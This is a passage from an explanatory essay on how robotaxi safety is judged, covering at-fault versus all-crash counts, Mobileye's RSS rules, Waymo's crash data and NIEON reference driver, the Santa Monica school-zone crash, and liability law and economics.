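Other people crash into the company's cars 3.5 times as often as they crash into human-driven cars, probably because of how the company's cars drive. The company can still truthfully advertise that its cars cause half as many crashes as human drivers.

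If the company paused after each crash and resumed whenever another party was found at fault, it would clear itself in 70 of 80 crashes, and every one of those findings could be correct. The problem would show up only when somebody compared those 70 crashes with the 20 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The total can also be misleading. If most of the 70 were bumps at walking pace, the robotaxis might have more crashes but fewer injuries. So it makes sense to count injuries separately, whoever caused them.

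### The case for counting fault

A car waiting at a red light can do very little about a drunk driver coming up behind it at 50 mph, but an all-crash count still includes that collision in the waiting car's record. A reader of Koopman's post illustrated the effect with the US road death rate, which is about 1.26 per 100 million miles. If an average driver is to blame for about half of the fatal crashes they are in, a perfect driver who never caused one would still have a rate of about 0.6. By that measure, a flawless driver looks only twice as good as an ordinary one. A regulator who grounded a fleet every time somebody hit it would be keeping careful drivers off the road for other people's mistakes.

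Fault is also easier to establish for a robotaxi than for most cars, because its sensors record the crash in detail.

Evasive moves carry their own risks. In *Waymo has a crash in Chandler, but is not at fault* (2018), Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, gives the example of a robotaxi that is second in line at a light when it detects a car speeding up behind it. It could swerve out of the lane, but then the speeding car would hit the first car in line and perhaps push it into cross traffic. Templeton adds that the courts might punish a swerve that went wrong, because the jury would see the person it hurt and never the person it saved, so "just sitting there is the low-risk choice" for liability.

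That is a fair reason not to demand extraordinary maneuvers from early robotaxis. But it also supports Koopman's worry about incentives, since a company that cares only about fault will program its cars to stay still.

Supporters of the at-fault count also argue that most crashes would disappear if every vehicle were a robotaxi and no robotaxi were ever at fault. Whether they are right depends heavily on what counts as fault, which one company has tried to define mathematically.

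### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, so it has an interest in how people judge such systems. Its researchers, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin by pointing out that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. On a busy highway, with cars on every side, it has no escape if one of them swerves into it. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash and can make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into five rules:

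1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on the right of way when others fail to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they work out the shortest safe gap between two cars traveling in the same direction:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

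- d is the gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car. (If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.)
- v is the rear car's speed, and u is the front car's speed.
- t is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate before it responds.
- b is the least braking that the rear car will apply once it responds.
- B is the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for from the front car.

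The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes at rate B, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes only at rate b. The gap has to cover the difference between their stopping distances.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 18 meters per second, about 40 mph. Let t be 0.5 seconds, a be 2 m/s², b be 6 m/s² and B be 8 m/s². These values are illustrative, since the researchers want regulators to set them. The rear car travels 9.25 meters before it brakes and 30.1 meters while braking. The front car takes 20.25 meters to stop. So the safe gap is 9.25 + 30.1 − 20.25, or about 19 meters.

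Once the gap is shorter than that, the rear car must respond in time and brake at a rate of at least b, and the front car must not brake harder than B. If they crash, whichever car broke its duty is responsible.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², harder than B, it stops in 16.2 meters, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 16 mph. Under RSS, the front car would be at fault. Regulators could prevent such crashes by setting B very high, but at the extreme every car would have to treat the one ahead as if it were standing still. The gap at 40 mph would then be 39 meters, and traffic would hardly flow.

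The distance rule applies even when the front car has no good reason to brake. Suppose a robotaxi brakes at 7 m/s² for a plastic bag, with a human driver 19 meters behind who takes a full second to respond. With the other values unchanged, that driver should have left 32 meters. If they collide, the human is at fault under this part of RSS. So a fleet could follow the distance rule and still have the rear-end crashes that Koopman describes. The Mobileye researchers warn that overly defensive driving confuses other people, but they treat this mainly as a problem of usefulness, because such cars would block traffic.

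The duty to avoid a crash is a separate rule that applies even when the other car is clearly in the wrong. Suppose a car drifts into the robotaxi's lane and doesn't correct itself. The robotaxi has to assume the other car will continue as it is and look for a way to avoid the crash, such as by braking, moving over, or both. The move must prevent the collision and end the danger while staying within set limits on braking and steering and respecting the robotaxi's duties to everyone else nearby. If such a move exists, the robotaxi has to make it.

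Under RSS, a car can therefore be at fault when somebody else broke a rule first. Even with the right of way, the Uber in the 2017 Tempe crash would have had to satisfy the rules on poor visibility and avoidable crashes. Anyone using blame under RSS as a condition for resuming deployment would have to examine the car's logs, which a simple fault test doesn't require.

### The Las Vegas shuttle

On November 8, 2017, a truck hit a self-driving shuttle in downtown Las Vegas on the shuttle's first day of carrying passengers. The French company Navya built the shuttle, and the transport company Keolis ran it on a 0.6-mile loop. According to Fortune (2017), city officials quickly announced that the shuttle was not at fault and "did what it was supposed to do".

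The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019) largely supports them. The shuttle detected the truck from 45 meters away as the truck backed toward an alley. It began to slow at 30 meters and was almost stationary at 3.1 meters, when the attendant pressed an emergency stop button. The truck kept moving toward the shuttle while the attendant and some of the seven passengers waved at the driver and the attendant banged on the window. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tire hit it. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles stayed in service.

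Police cited the truck driver for backing into a one-way, exit-only alley. The driver had seen the shuttle coming and assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away, then looked elsewhere to check for parked cars and a pedestrian.

In eleven seconds, most human drivers would have used the horn, and Templeton thinks most would have backed up. The shuttle did neither. It had no steering wheel or pedals, and its horn and manual controls were on a handheld controller that the attendant had left in a storage space. The attendant considered driving the shuttle manually but felt there was too little time, and Keolis's policy was that manual mode wasn't for emergencies.

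The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's decision to back into the alley and expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It also found that the attendant's not being in a position to take manual control in an emergency was a contributing factor. Keolis then told its attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it at hand.

The damage was minor, a dented panel. The shuttle had stopped, which was the most important thing for it to do, and the NTSB's report doesn't establish whether the road behind it was clear. But the city's verdict, though correct, didn't indicate the one thing that Keolis needed to change. The verdict would have been the same if the vehicle at the alley entrance had been moving faster and the shuttle had been full.

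### What the data show on both measures

Insurance claims are the nearest thing to a large at-fault count. When a driver runs into the back of a stopped Waymo, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer, so it never appears in Waymo's liability record. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the main claims study. Two other comparisons count crashes whoever caused them:

| Study | Miles without a human driver | What it counts | Waymo compared with human drivers |
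|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Liability claims | 88% fewer for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | All crashes serious enough to report to police | 68% lower rate |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | All crashes with a reported injury | 82% fewer |

The independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Robotaxi companies must report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, had to make the companies' reports comparable with police reports. They read the federal reports on 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those 64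 crashes equal a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

In rear-end crashes between two vehicles, Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, though that figure rests on only two crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo cars 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human-driven cars. The uncertainty runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the difference could be chance. But if Waymo's braking came close to doubling the rate at which other drivers hit its cars from behind, the increase should have appeared in these figures.

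The same study allows a rough comparison of the two measures. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles, but they made no such judgment for human drivers. If each human crash had exactly one main contributor, the human figure would be about 2.2. Waymo's rate of causing crashes would then be about 90% lower than the human rate, close to the result from the insurance claims. Its rate for all crashes is 68% lower, so the cars would look about three times as good when measured by fault as when every crash is counted.

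On the same assumption, Waymo cars were in about 40% fewer crashes that somebody else mainly caused. This may be because Waymo is good at avoiding other people's mistakes, as Koopman wants, or because it drives on easier streets. Nearly half of its crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and the study couldn't adjust for this difference.

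In its latest figures, released in September, Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. It bases the human figure on police data from the same counties, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that allowance, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

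The improvement varies widely by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where the human rate would predict 404. In front-to-rear crashes it had 88 against a predicted 169, a drop of only 48%. These make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth for human drivers. The IIHS study suggests that the Waymo is usually the car in front. A careful driver can do the least to avoid a crash in that position, but odd braking could also cause such crashes, and these totals can't distinguish between the two explanations.

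There are other limits to these comparisons:

- They cover only Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate a comparable rate.
- An empty car has nobody in it to injure. According to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. This lowers its injury rate, though not its total crash rate.
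- The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person. (Models of a careful driver provide a stricter comparison.)
- Waymo keeps changing its cars and software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, makes this point in Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Some of the 271 million miles describe a system that is no longer on the road.

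Waymo's vehicles have still been in far too few fatal crashes to establish a rate. In around 100 million miles they were in two, one involving three vehicles and the other seven. Koopman splits each death equally among the vehicles in the crash, which gave Waymo a third of one death and a seventh of another, or 0.47 in total. Koopman called this roughly comparable to a human figure of 0.63 to 0.7. But 0.63 is the probability of at least one fatal crash in that distance at the national rate Koopman assumes, while the expected number of fatal crashes is one. So on these two crashes, Waymo's record looked better than Koopman's comparison implies.

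Some dangers appear in neither count. In November 2026, California's DMV barred driverless Waymos from freeways after several drove into a closed construction zone. Sataua reports no injuries or collisions, so there was no fault to assign. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites San Francisco's fire department, which reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. A robotaxi that stops when it can't interpret its surroundings may lower its own risk of a crash while delaying an ambulance.

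### Would most crashes vanish if no vehicle were ever at fault?

For collisions between vehicles, the claim is fairly plausible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a version of it, in which no two cars collide if every car follows the RSS rules. Before two cars can touch, the gap between them must become unsafe. At that moment both cars begin the required response, which keeps them apart until the gap is safe again or they have stopped. The same argument applies to every later unsafe moment. For cars following one another in a lane, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result with a computer program that checks proofs.

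The proof assumes that every car senses its surroundings correctly, responds in time, has working brakes, and never brakes harder than the agreed limit. Real robotaxis won't always meet these conditions. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise cars in 2023. A fleet of robotaxis would also share the road with pedestrians and cyclists. Even so, the IIHS figures give the claim some support. If every car ran into the one ahead as rarely as Waymo's cars do, rear-end crashes would fall by around 90%.

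The trouble is the long period before then, when robotaxis and human drivers share the road. The invented fleet shows what could happen. In all-human traffic, each driver is in four crashes per million miles, but each crash involves two cars, so there are two separate crashes for every million miles driven. Robotaxis cause one crash per million of their own miles. Human drivers hit them seven times per million miles when all the other traffic is human, and less often as human drivers become rarer. If robotaxis make up a share p of traffic, the number of crashes per million miles is:

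p + 7p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + 4p − 5p²

The terms on the left are crashes that robotaxis cause, crashes in which people hit robotaxis, and crashes in which people hit each other.

| Robotaxis' share of traffic | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

As robotaxis' share of traffic grows, crashes first rise by 40%, and they don't fall below the starting level until robotaxis make up more than four-fifths of traffic. The supporters are right about the highest share in the table, where crashes have halved.

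In this simple model, when every car is a robotaxi, the crash rate depends only on how often robotaxis cause crashes. When the first few robotaxis join human traffic, total crashes rise if a robotaxi is in more crashes of all kinds than the human-driven car it replaces, and fall if it is in fewer. The invented fleet would raise the total, while Waymo's would lower it on the IIHS figures. Robotaxis are still a small share of traffic, so the count of all crashes is much more relevant than the count of at-fault crashes to a company deciding whether to resume deployment.

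## How can one tell whether a crash could have been avoided?

A fleet's crash rate can show that its cars avoid more crashes than people do, but not whether they should have avoided a particular one. For that, engineers use counterfactual analysis, which means rerunning a crash with something changed. Volvo did this when it simulated Elaine Herzberg's walk across Mill Avenue with its own emergency braking switched on. The usual procedure has three steps:

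1. Reconstruct the crash from logs, video and police files, to get everyone's position and speed at each moment.
2. Replace the system with a reference driver, and choose the moment when that driver takes over.
3. Run the crash again, and compare whether anyone gets hit and how hard.

Whether a crash could have been avoided depends heavily on the reference driver, the hypothetical driver imagined in the system's place. A driver who reacts instantly could avoid nearly every crash, while a drunk driver could avoid far fewer. The answer also depends on when the reference driver is assumed to take over, which gets much less attention.

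### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its software with a model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". A conflict here is a situation in which there will be a crash unless somebody brakes or swerves hard. The model represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that no such person exists. (All four authors worked at Waymo. They wrote the paper in 2022, and the engineering society SAE International published it in April 2026.)

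NIEON's response time varies with the situation. An analyst marks the moment when something first looks wrong, and the moment when the danger has become plain. The gap between them is the ramp-up time, and the model sets:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Waymo fits a and b to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. The modeled driver responds sooner when the car ahead slams on its brakes than when it slows gently, because the danger becomes clear faster. The modeled driver then either brakes, reaching a maximum deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in a little over a quarter of a second, or brakes and swerves.

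A smaller value of the constant a makes the comparison stricter, because the modeled human reacts faster and is harder to beat. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo uses NIEON as the pass mark when it tests its software in staged conflicts. It uses a smaller a for conflicts with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, than for those with vehicles.

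The result still depends on the analyst's judgment. People following the same written guidelines could disagree about when a drifting car first looked wrong, and a difference of a few tenths of a second can change whether the modeled driver crashes.

### Rerunning fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo tested both its software and NIEON on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where it runs robotaxis. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know who would use its work, reconstructed 91 of the 107 fatal crashes there between 2008 and 2017. Waymo then excluded vehicles unlike its own and roads where its cars couldn't drive at the time. That left 91 vehicles in 72 crashes for the software to replace, of which 52 were initiators and 39 were responders.

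In simulation, Waymo's software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the initiator. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the original drivers had done things like running red lights, while the software drove as it normally does, which includes stopping at red lights.

The responder cases were a better test:

| Outcome in the 39 responder cases | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
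| Avoided without emergency action | 20 | Not tested |
| Avoided by braking or swerving hard | 12 | 10 |
| Crashed after a conflict | 4 | 6 |
| Hit from behind | 3 | Not tested |

Scanlon and colleagues estimate that, in the 16 conflicts that both the software and NIEON faced, the software cut the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON cut it by 84%. All six of NIEON's crashes involved someone turning left across its path, and in three of them it hadn't started to respond before impact.

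I would not put much weight on a difference of two crashes, in a company's own simulation of its own product.

A set of crashes by human drivers also leaves out the crashes that only a robotaxi would have, such as one caused by braking for a plastic bag. The first row of the table shows that the software avoided more crashes by driving cautiously before any emergency than by reacting well to one.

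NIEON can't be a benchmark for that caution, because it takes over from the simulated Waymo car only once a conflict has begun, at whatever speed the car was already traveling. In one case, this made NIEON do slightly worse than the human in the original crash. The human had been driving just below the speed limit, but NIEON took over from a Waymo car traveling at exactly the limit and hit the turning vehicle a little harder. Scanlon and colleagues say that their comparison covers only the response to a conflict, and that judging how well a car avoids conflicts would take another model.

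### Reference drivers in law

Regulators also use reference drivers. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping systems for highways specifies how the systems must perform using a driver with a fixed response time. This is easy to apply, since any two laboratories should get the same answer. Scanlon and colleagues object that real response times depend on how quickly a danger develops, and that it is often unclear when to start timing the response.

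British law takes nearly the opposite approach. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The phrase resembles the test for the offense of careless driving, which is driving worse than a competent and careful driver would. The standard covers speed, spacing and attention from the beginning of the trip, but nobody can calculate what it requires. The Act applies it to the safety of vehicles in general. Judging a single crash by it means extending it beyond that use, and people can disagree about the result.

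### Santa Monica, January 23, 2026

At about 8:30 on a Friday morning, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, traveling at 17 mph, braked, hit her near its right headlight, and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

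The speed limit there was 25 mph. About 40 feet earlier, it had been 15.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo doesn't name the model there, but the description fits NIEON. The Robot Report points out that the figure is hard to verify because Waymo hadn't released a video.

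If the figures are right, the quick response helped the girl, because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the Waymo car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby. The investigation covers how the software, which an estimated 3,067 vehicles use, is meant to behave around schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits.

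Some people treated the early facts as a verdict. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) said a federal report had concluded that the robotaxi did not behave recklessly. The NTSB's published account contains no such conclusion. In early September 2026, the board still called its information preliminary and had not determined a probable cause.

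### How much difference would a slower approach have made?

For a car braking at a constant rate:

v² − u² = 2bd

- v is the speed when the brakes take hold.
- u is the speed at impact.
- b is the braking rate.
- d is the distance covered while braking.

Waymo's figures give 17² − 6² = 253. With the same braking, a car starting at the square root of 253, about 15.9 mph, stops in the same distance. So if the Waymo had been going about one mile per hour slower, it would have stopped just short of the girl. It would also have stopped if the 15 mph zone had continued for another 40 feet and the car had obeyed it.

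This is a rough calculation, for several reasons:

- It ignores the distance the car covers before it brakes. A slower car covers less, which leaves it more room. If the software took half a second to respond, the car could have been doing about 16.3 mph.
- Waymo gave rounded speeds. If the impact was at 5 mph, the car could have been doing about 16.2 mph.
- It treats the girl as standing still. She was running from the car's left to its right and had almost cleared it, so a slower car might have passed behind her. She might also have seen it and stopped.
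- Real brakes take a moment to reach full force.

By the same formula, braking at 8.3 m/s², the Waymo would need about 3 meters to slow from 17 mph to 6, and the model human would need about 1.1 meters to slow from 17 to 14. So the model human started to brake about 1.9 meters after the Waymo did, which at 17 mph is a quarter of a second.

Suppose, then, that the Waymo responded half a second after the girl came into view, and the model human after three-quarters of a second. The table shows the speed at which each would have hit her after approaching at different speeds:

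| Approach speed | Waymo | Model human |
|---|---|---|
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 14 mph | 20 mph |
| 25 mph | 23 mph | 25 mph |

The half second is a guess, and other plausible values would change most of these figures by a mile or two per hour. But the Waymo would still do at least as well as the model human in every row, because the two always approach at the same speed and the Waymo reacts sooner. At the legal limit of 25 mph, it would have hit the girl at about 23 mph, and Waymo could still have truthfully said that an attentive human would have hit her harder.

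A human with ordinary reactions who had slowed to 13 mph before the child appeared would have done better than the Waymo did at 17 mph. A model that starts when the child appears leaves out any earlier slowing, so it can't be used to make that comparison.

### A model that anticipates

In June, Waymo (2026) announced a newer model called ReD, for "Reference Driver", which it describes as careful and competent. Waymo says ReD can also represent how a driver anticipates a risk and avoids a conflict altogether, which the Santa Monica comparison did not do. But Waymo gave no result for that crash in the announcement.

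*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that keeps predicting what another vehicle will do, and at first expects it to follow the rules. If the vehicle doesn't, the driver's surprise builds up, and once it passes a threshold, the driver makes a new plan. The researchers tested the model on a car braking ahead, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and a car turning right without yielding. Each test involved one other vehicle, and none involved a pedestrian.

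The model is realistic enough to crash in situations where people do. When the oncoming car came across at a medium angle, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. With ten times as many plans to consider, it crashed in 52%. This is a problem for using such a model to decide which crashes were avoidable, because a computer that can consider more options may be able to avoid a crash that an attentive person could not.

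Faster reactions didn't always help, either. A version that responded at once, without waiting for surprise to build up, avoided every crash with a right-turning car that hadn't stopped first. But when the oncoming car drifted over at a shallow angle, this version usually braked to a halt too early and then couldn't steer out of the way.

### The argument over context

Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that companies focus too much on reaction speed. He wants them to compare their cars with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks. A child running out from between cars at a school drop-off is an ordinary risk. He makes the same point about a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door six days earlier, which Zoox said was unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have noticed that someone was about to get out of the parked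 car, and slowed down or moved over.

Koopman admits he doesn't know whether either car had adjusted its driving. He assumes neither had, because the companies would have said so otherwise. That assumption seems a bit hasty in Waymo's case, since its car was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. The car may have slowed because of the school, or it may still have been speeding up after its turn. Waymo could tell which from its logs.

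Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) is sympathetic to Koopman's standard and compares it to what people expect of a bus driver, but also raises several objections.

One difficulty is hindsight. After a crash, someone can always say that the car should have gone slower. Two good bus drivers might pass the same school at different speeds without either being wrong, and nobody has said in advance what "reasonable" means for software. The table above is open to this criticism, because almost any crash could have been avoided at a low enough speed. The newsletter replies that the warning signs in Santa Monica were obvious beforehand, and that aviation and medicine judge professionals without treating every bad outcome as a mistake. Another safeguard would be to write a rule for school drop-offs and check it against all the trips that ended safely, as well as the one that didn't.

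Another objection is that informal expectations become rules. If regulators make companies explain their cars' speed after every serious crash, the explanations will become expectations, and then grounds for lawsuits. Robotaxis might end up driving only on wide, empty streets after midnight. The newsletter describes the worry as serious but that outcome as unlikely, and recommends that regulators state plainly that a crash in a difficult place doesn't imply fault.

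It is less troubled by the complaint that nobody inspects a human driver's thoughts after a crash. Investigators would do so if they could.

The paper treats the harm from delay as the hardest objection to dismiss. While a company works to meet a higher standard, people who may be drunk or tired drive the miles its cars would have driven. The paper replies that this objection would justify deploying any system that drives better than the average person, however it behaves around children. The harm also depends on what the standard requires. Driving 100 meters past a school at 13 mph instead of 17 takes about four seconds longer. If the standard requires a lower speed near schools, the company may be able to make the change without keeping its cars off the road for long.

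The newsletter proposes firm rules where the danger is obvious, such as in school zones, and mandatory disclosure everywhere else. Firm rules would address much of the worry about hindsight, but they would not cover a crash just outside a zone, as when the girl in Santa Monica ran out 40 feet past the end of the slower zone.

### Does a careful legal inquiry already cover this?

The best defense of the fault test is that legal fault has never depended only on who broke a rule first. In *Davies v. Mann*, an English case from 1842, a man left his donkey on a public road with its front feet tied together, and a wagon ran it over. The owner won, even though he shouldn't have left the donkey there, because the driver could have avoided hitting it with ordinary care.

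The case led to the doctrine of last clear chance. At the time, injured people who were even slightly careless usually got nothing. The doctrine let them recover damages if the other party had the last real opportunity to prevent the harm and carelessly missed it. Most American states have since replaced both rules with comparative fault, though a few still use them.

Last clear chance fits the death of Elaine Herzberg quite well. She crossed unlawfully, but Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The doctrine doesn't help much with the Waymo crash in Santa Monica. Like NIEON, it applies only to what a driver could have done after the danger arose, and by then the Waymo had very little time and seems to have used it well.

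Under ordinary negligence law, a court can look further back and consider whether 17 mph was a careful speed. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) proposes holding a "computer driver" to the same negligence standard as a human one, with the manufacturer responsible for its conduct. This would cost victims of routine crashes less than suing over a product's design. A good overall record would be no defense, just as forty years of safe driving doesn't excuse someone who runs a red light drunk.

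If an operator had to pass that test before resuming deployment, the fault test would be much stronger. But even Koopman and Widen don't think it would be enough without a count of all crashes. They would let a company call itself blameless only if its share of the fault was negligible, perhaps below a few percent.

Juries may well demand more of a robotaxi than of a human driver. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi expect lawyers to argue in almost any crash that the car's sensors should have let it avoid the collision, even if somebody else caused the danger. They also expect courts to compare the car with other automated cars, not human drivers, and to consider only the type of crash in question. When people sued General Motors over pickup trucks with side-mounted gas tanks, the company argued that the trucks were safer overall, but juries focused on side impacts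 and awarded enormous damages.

Marchant and Bazzi think this is unfair to manufacturers. Before a crash, engineers must choose among an almost unlimited number of possible improvements. Afterward, an expert can point to the few lines of code that would have prevented it. That is a good reason for caution about damages, especially punitive damages, but a poor reason to resume deployment without the change.

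A legal inquiry this thorough is also rare. Marchant and Bazzi note that it is expensive to prove a defect in an automated car, especially one that didn't cause the danger.

Many cases that reach the courts end in a settlement. In December 2017, a Cruise car in San Francisco began to change lanes, then moved back toward the center lane, where it and a motorcyclist named Oscar Nilsson collided. Police reported that Nilsson was entirely at fault, but he sued General Motors. The company settled within six months on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether a better lane change would have avoided the crash.

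## What does strict liability do to a developer's incentives?

Under strict liability, Oscar Nilsson would have needed to show only that the Cruise car injured him, not that it changed lanes badly. The law might still have let General Motors use his own mistakes as a defense. Economists care about this rule mainly because of its effects before a crash. A company that must pay for injuries regardless of fault has a reason to prevent even those that are not its fault.

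In this section, strict liability means full strict liability, under which the plaintiff does not have to prove a defect. American courts rarely apply it to driving. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, points out in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) that they generally require an activity to be both dangerous and uncommon. He thinks they should drop the requirement that it be uncommon.

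### Care, miles and research

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) distinguishes how carefully people do something risky from how much of it they do, which is their activity level. For a robotaxi company, the activity level is mostly the number of miles driven.

Suppose a robotaxi company can choose among three levels of care, and nobody outside its cars can affect the risk. The figures are invented and are in dollars per 1,000 miles. Expected harm is the average cost of the injuries and damage the cars do to other people.

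| Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's cost under negligence | Company's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| 70 | 30 | 100 | 70 | 100 |

Spending $30 is efficient because it gives the lowest total cost. Spending $70 instead would cost $40 more and prevent only $20 more harm.

If courts know these figures, they will treat $30 of care as reasonable. Under negligence, a company that spends nothing pays for all $100 of harm, while one that spends $30 owes no damages, so the company spends $30. Under strict liability, the company pays for both the care and the harm. Its costs then match society's, so it also spends $30.

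Negligence and strict liability lead the company to take the same care, which still leaves $50 of harm. Victims bear that harm under negligence, and the company bears it under strict liability.

The liability rule affects how much the company drives. Suppose it could send empty cars across town at night to be ready for the morning, earning $60 per 1,000 miles before the costs of care and crashes. Under negligence, the company spends $30 on care and keeps $30. But the trips also do $50 of harm, which the company doesn't pay for, so society loses $20 overall. Under strict liability, the company would lose that $20 itself, so it would leave the cars parked. In Shavell's example, taxis would raise their fares to cover the pedestrians they injure, so people would take fewer rides.

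Courts could try to solve this by making mileage part of reasonable care. They would then have to decide how far each person ought to drive and how much each industry ought to produce, and Shavell doubts they could do it well.

The same problem arises with anything else that courts leave out of the standard, including research. Suppose a research project could cut the remaining harm from $50 to $20 per 1,000 miles, and the fleet drives 100 million miles a year. The project would prevent $3 million of harm a year. The company would save that much in damages under strict liability, but nothing under negligence, because it already meets the standard. Success could even raise its costs under negligence, since courts might start to require the new system once it exists.

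*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) gives examples of questions about precautions that courts would struggle to answer, such as whether sensors should be able to detect black ice, how cars should communicate with each other, and how much testing a new material needs. Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to answer these questions, because the company gains from finding the answers itself.

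### When the injured person was at fault

Some of the remaining harm will come from crashes that somebody else started. Suppose the company could buy software that recognizes obstacles half a second sooner, for $10 per 1,000 miles. The software would prevent $25 of harm, all of it to people who had themselves broken a traffic rule. It is clearly worth buying, but whether the company buys it depends on how the law treats the victims' mistakes:

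| Rule | Damages the company saves | Does it buy the software? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if courts don't yet require the software | $0 | No |
| Strict liability with no defense | $25 | Yes |
| Strict liability, with victims bearing 80% of their losses | $5 | No |
| Strict liability with a full contributory negligence defense | $0 | No |

Contributory negligence is the defense that the injured person failed to take reasonable care. In its full form it defeats the claim, while comparative fault only reduces the damages. If the full defense is available, strict liability gives the company no more reason to avoid injuring careless people than negligence liability does. Uber might then have owed nothing for Elaine Herzberg's death, because she was crossing the road unlawfully.

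The defense affects only people who were careless themselves. A passenger who breaks a hip because a friend turned left without yielding could still claim in full.

In Shavell's model, people who know they will always be fully compensated have no reason to be careful, so strict liability works better with the defense than without it. With the defense, all potential victims take reasonable care, so it never applies and the company pays for all the remaining harm. In practice, pedestrians sometimes step into the road without looking, regardless of the law on damages. But they also have a strong reason to avoid being hit by a car even if someone else will pay the hospital bill, so the defense is less necessary for serious injuries than for minor property damage.

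Even in the model, strict liability with the defense leads careful pedestrians to walk more than is efficient, because they don't bear the cost of accidents. Shavell proved that no rule that divides the loss between the two sides based on their care and the harm done can make both sides' activity levels efficient. Each side would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible if one is compensating the other.

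### When two automated cars collide

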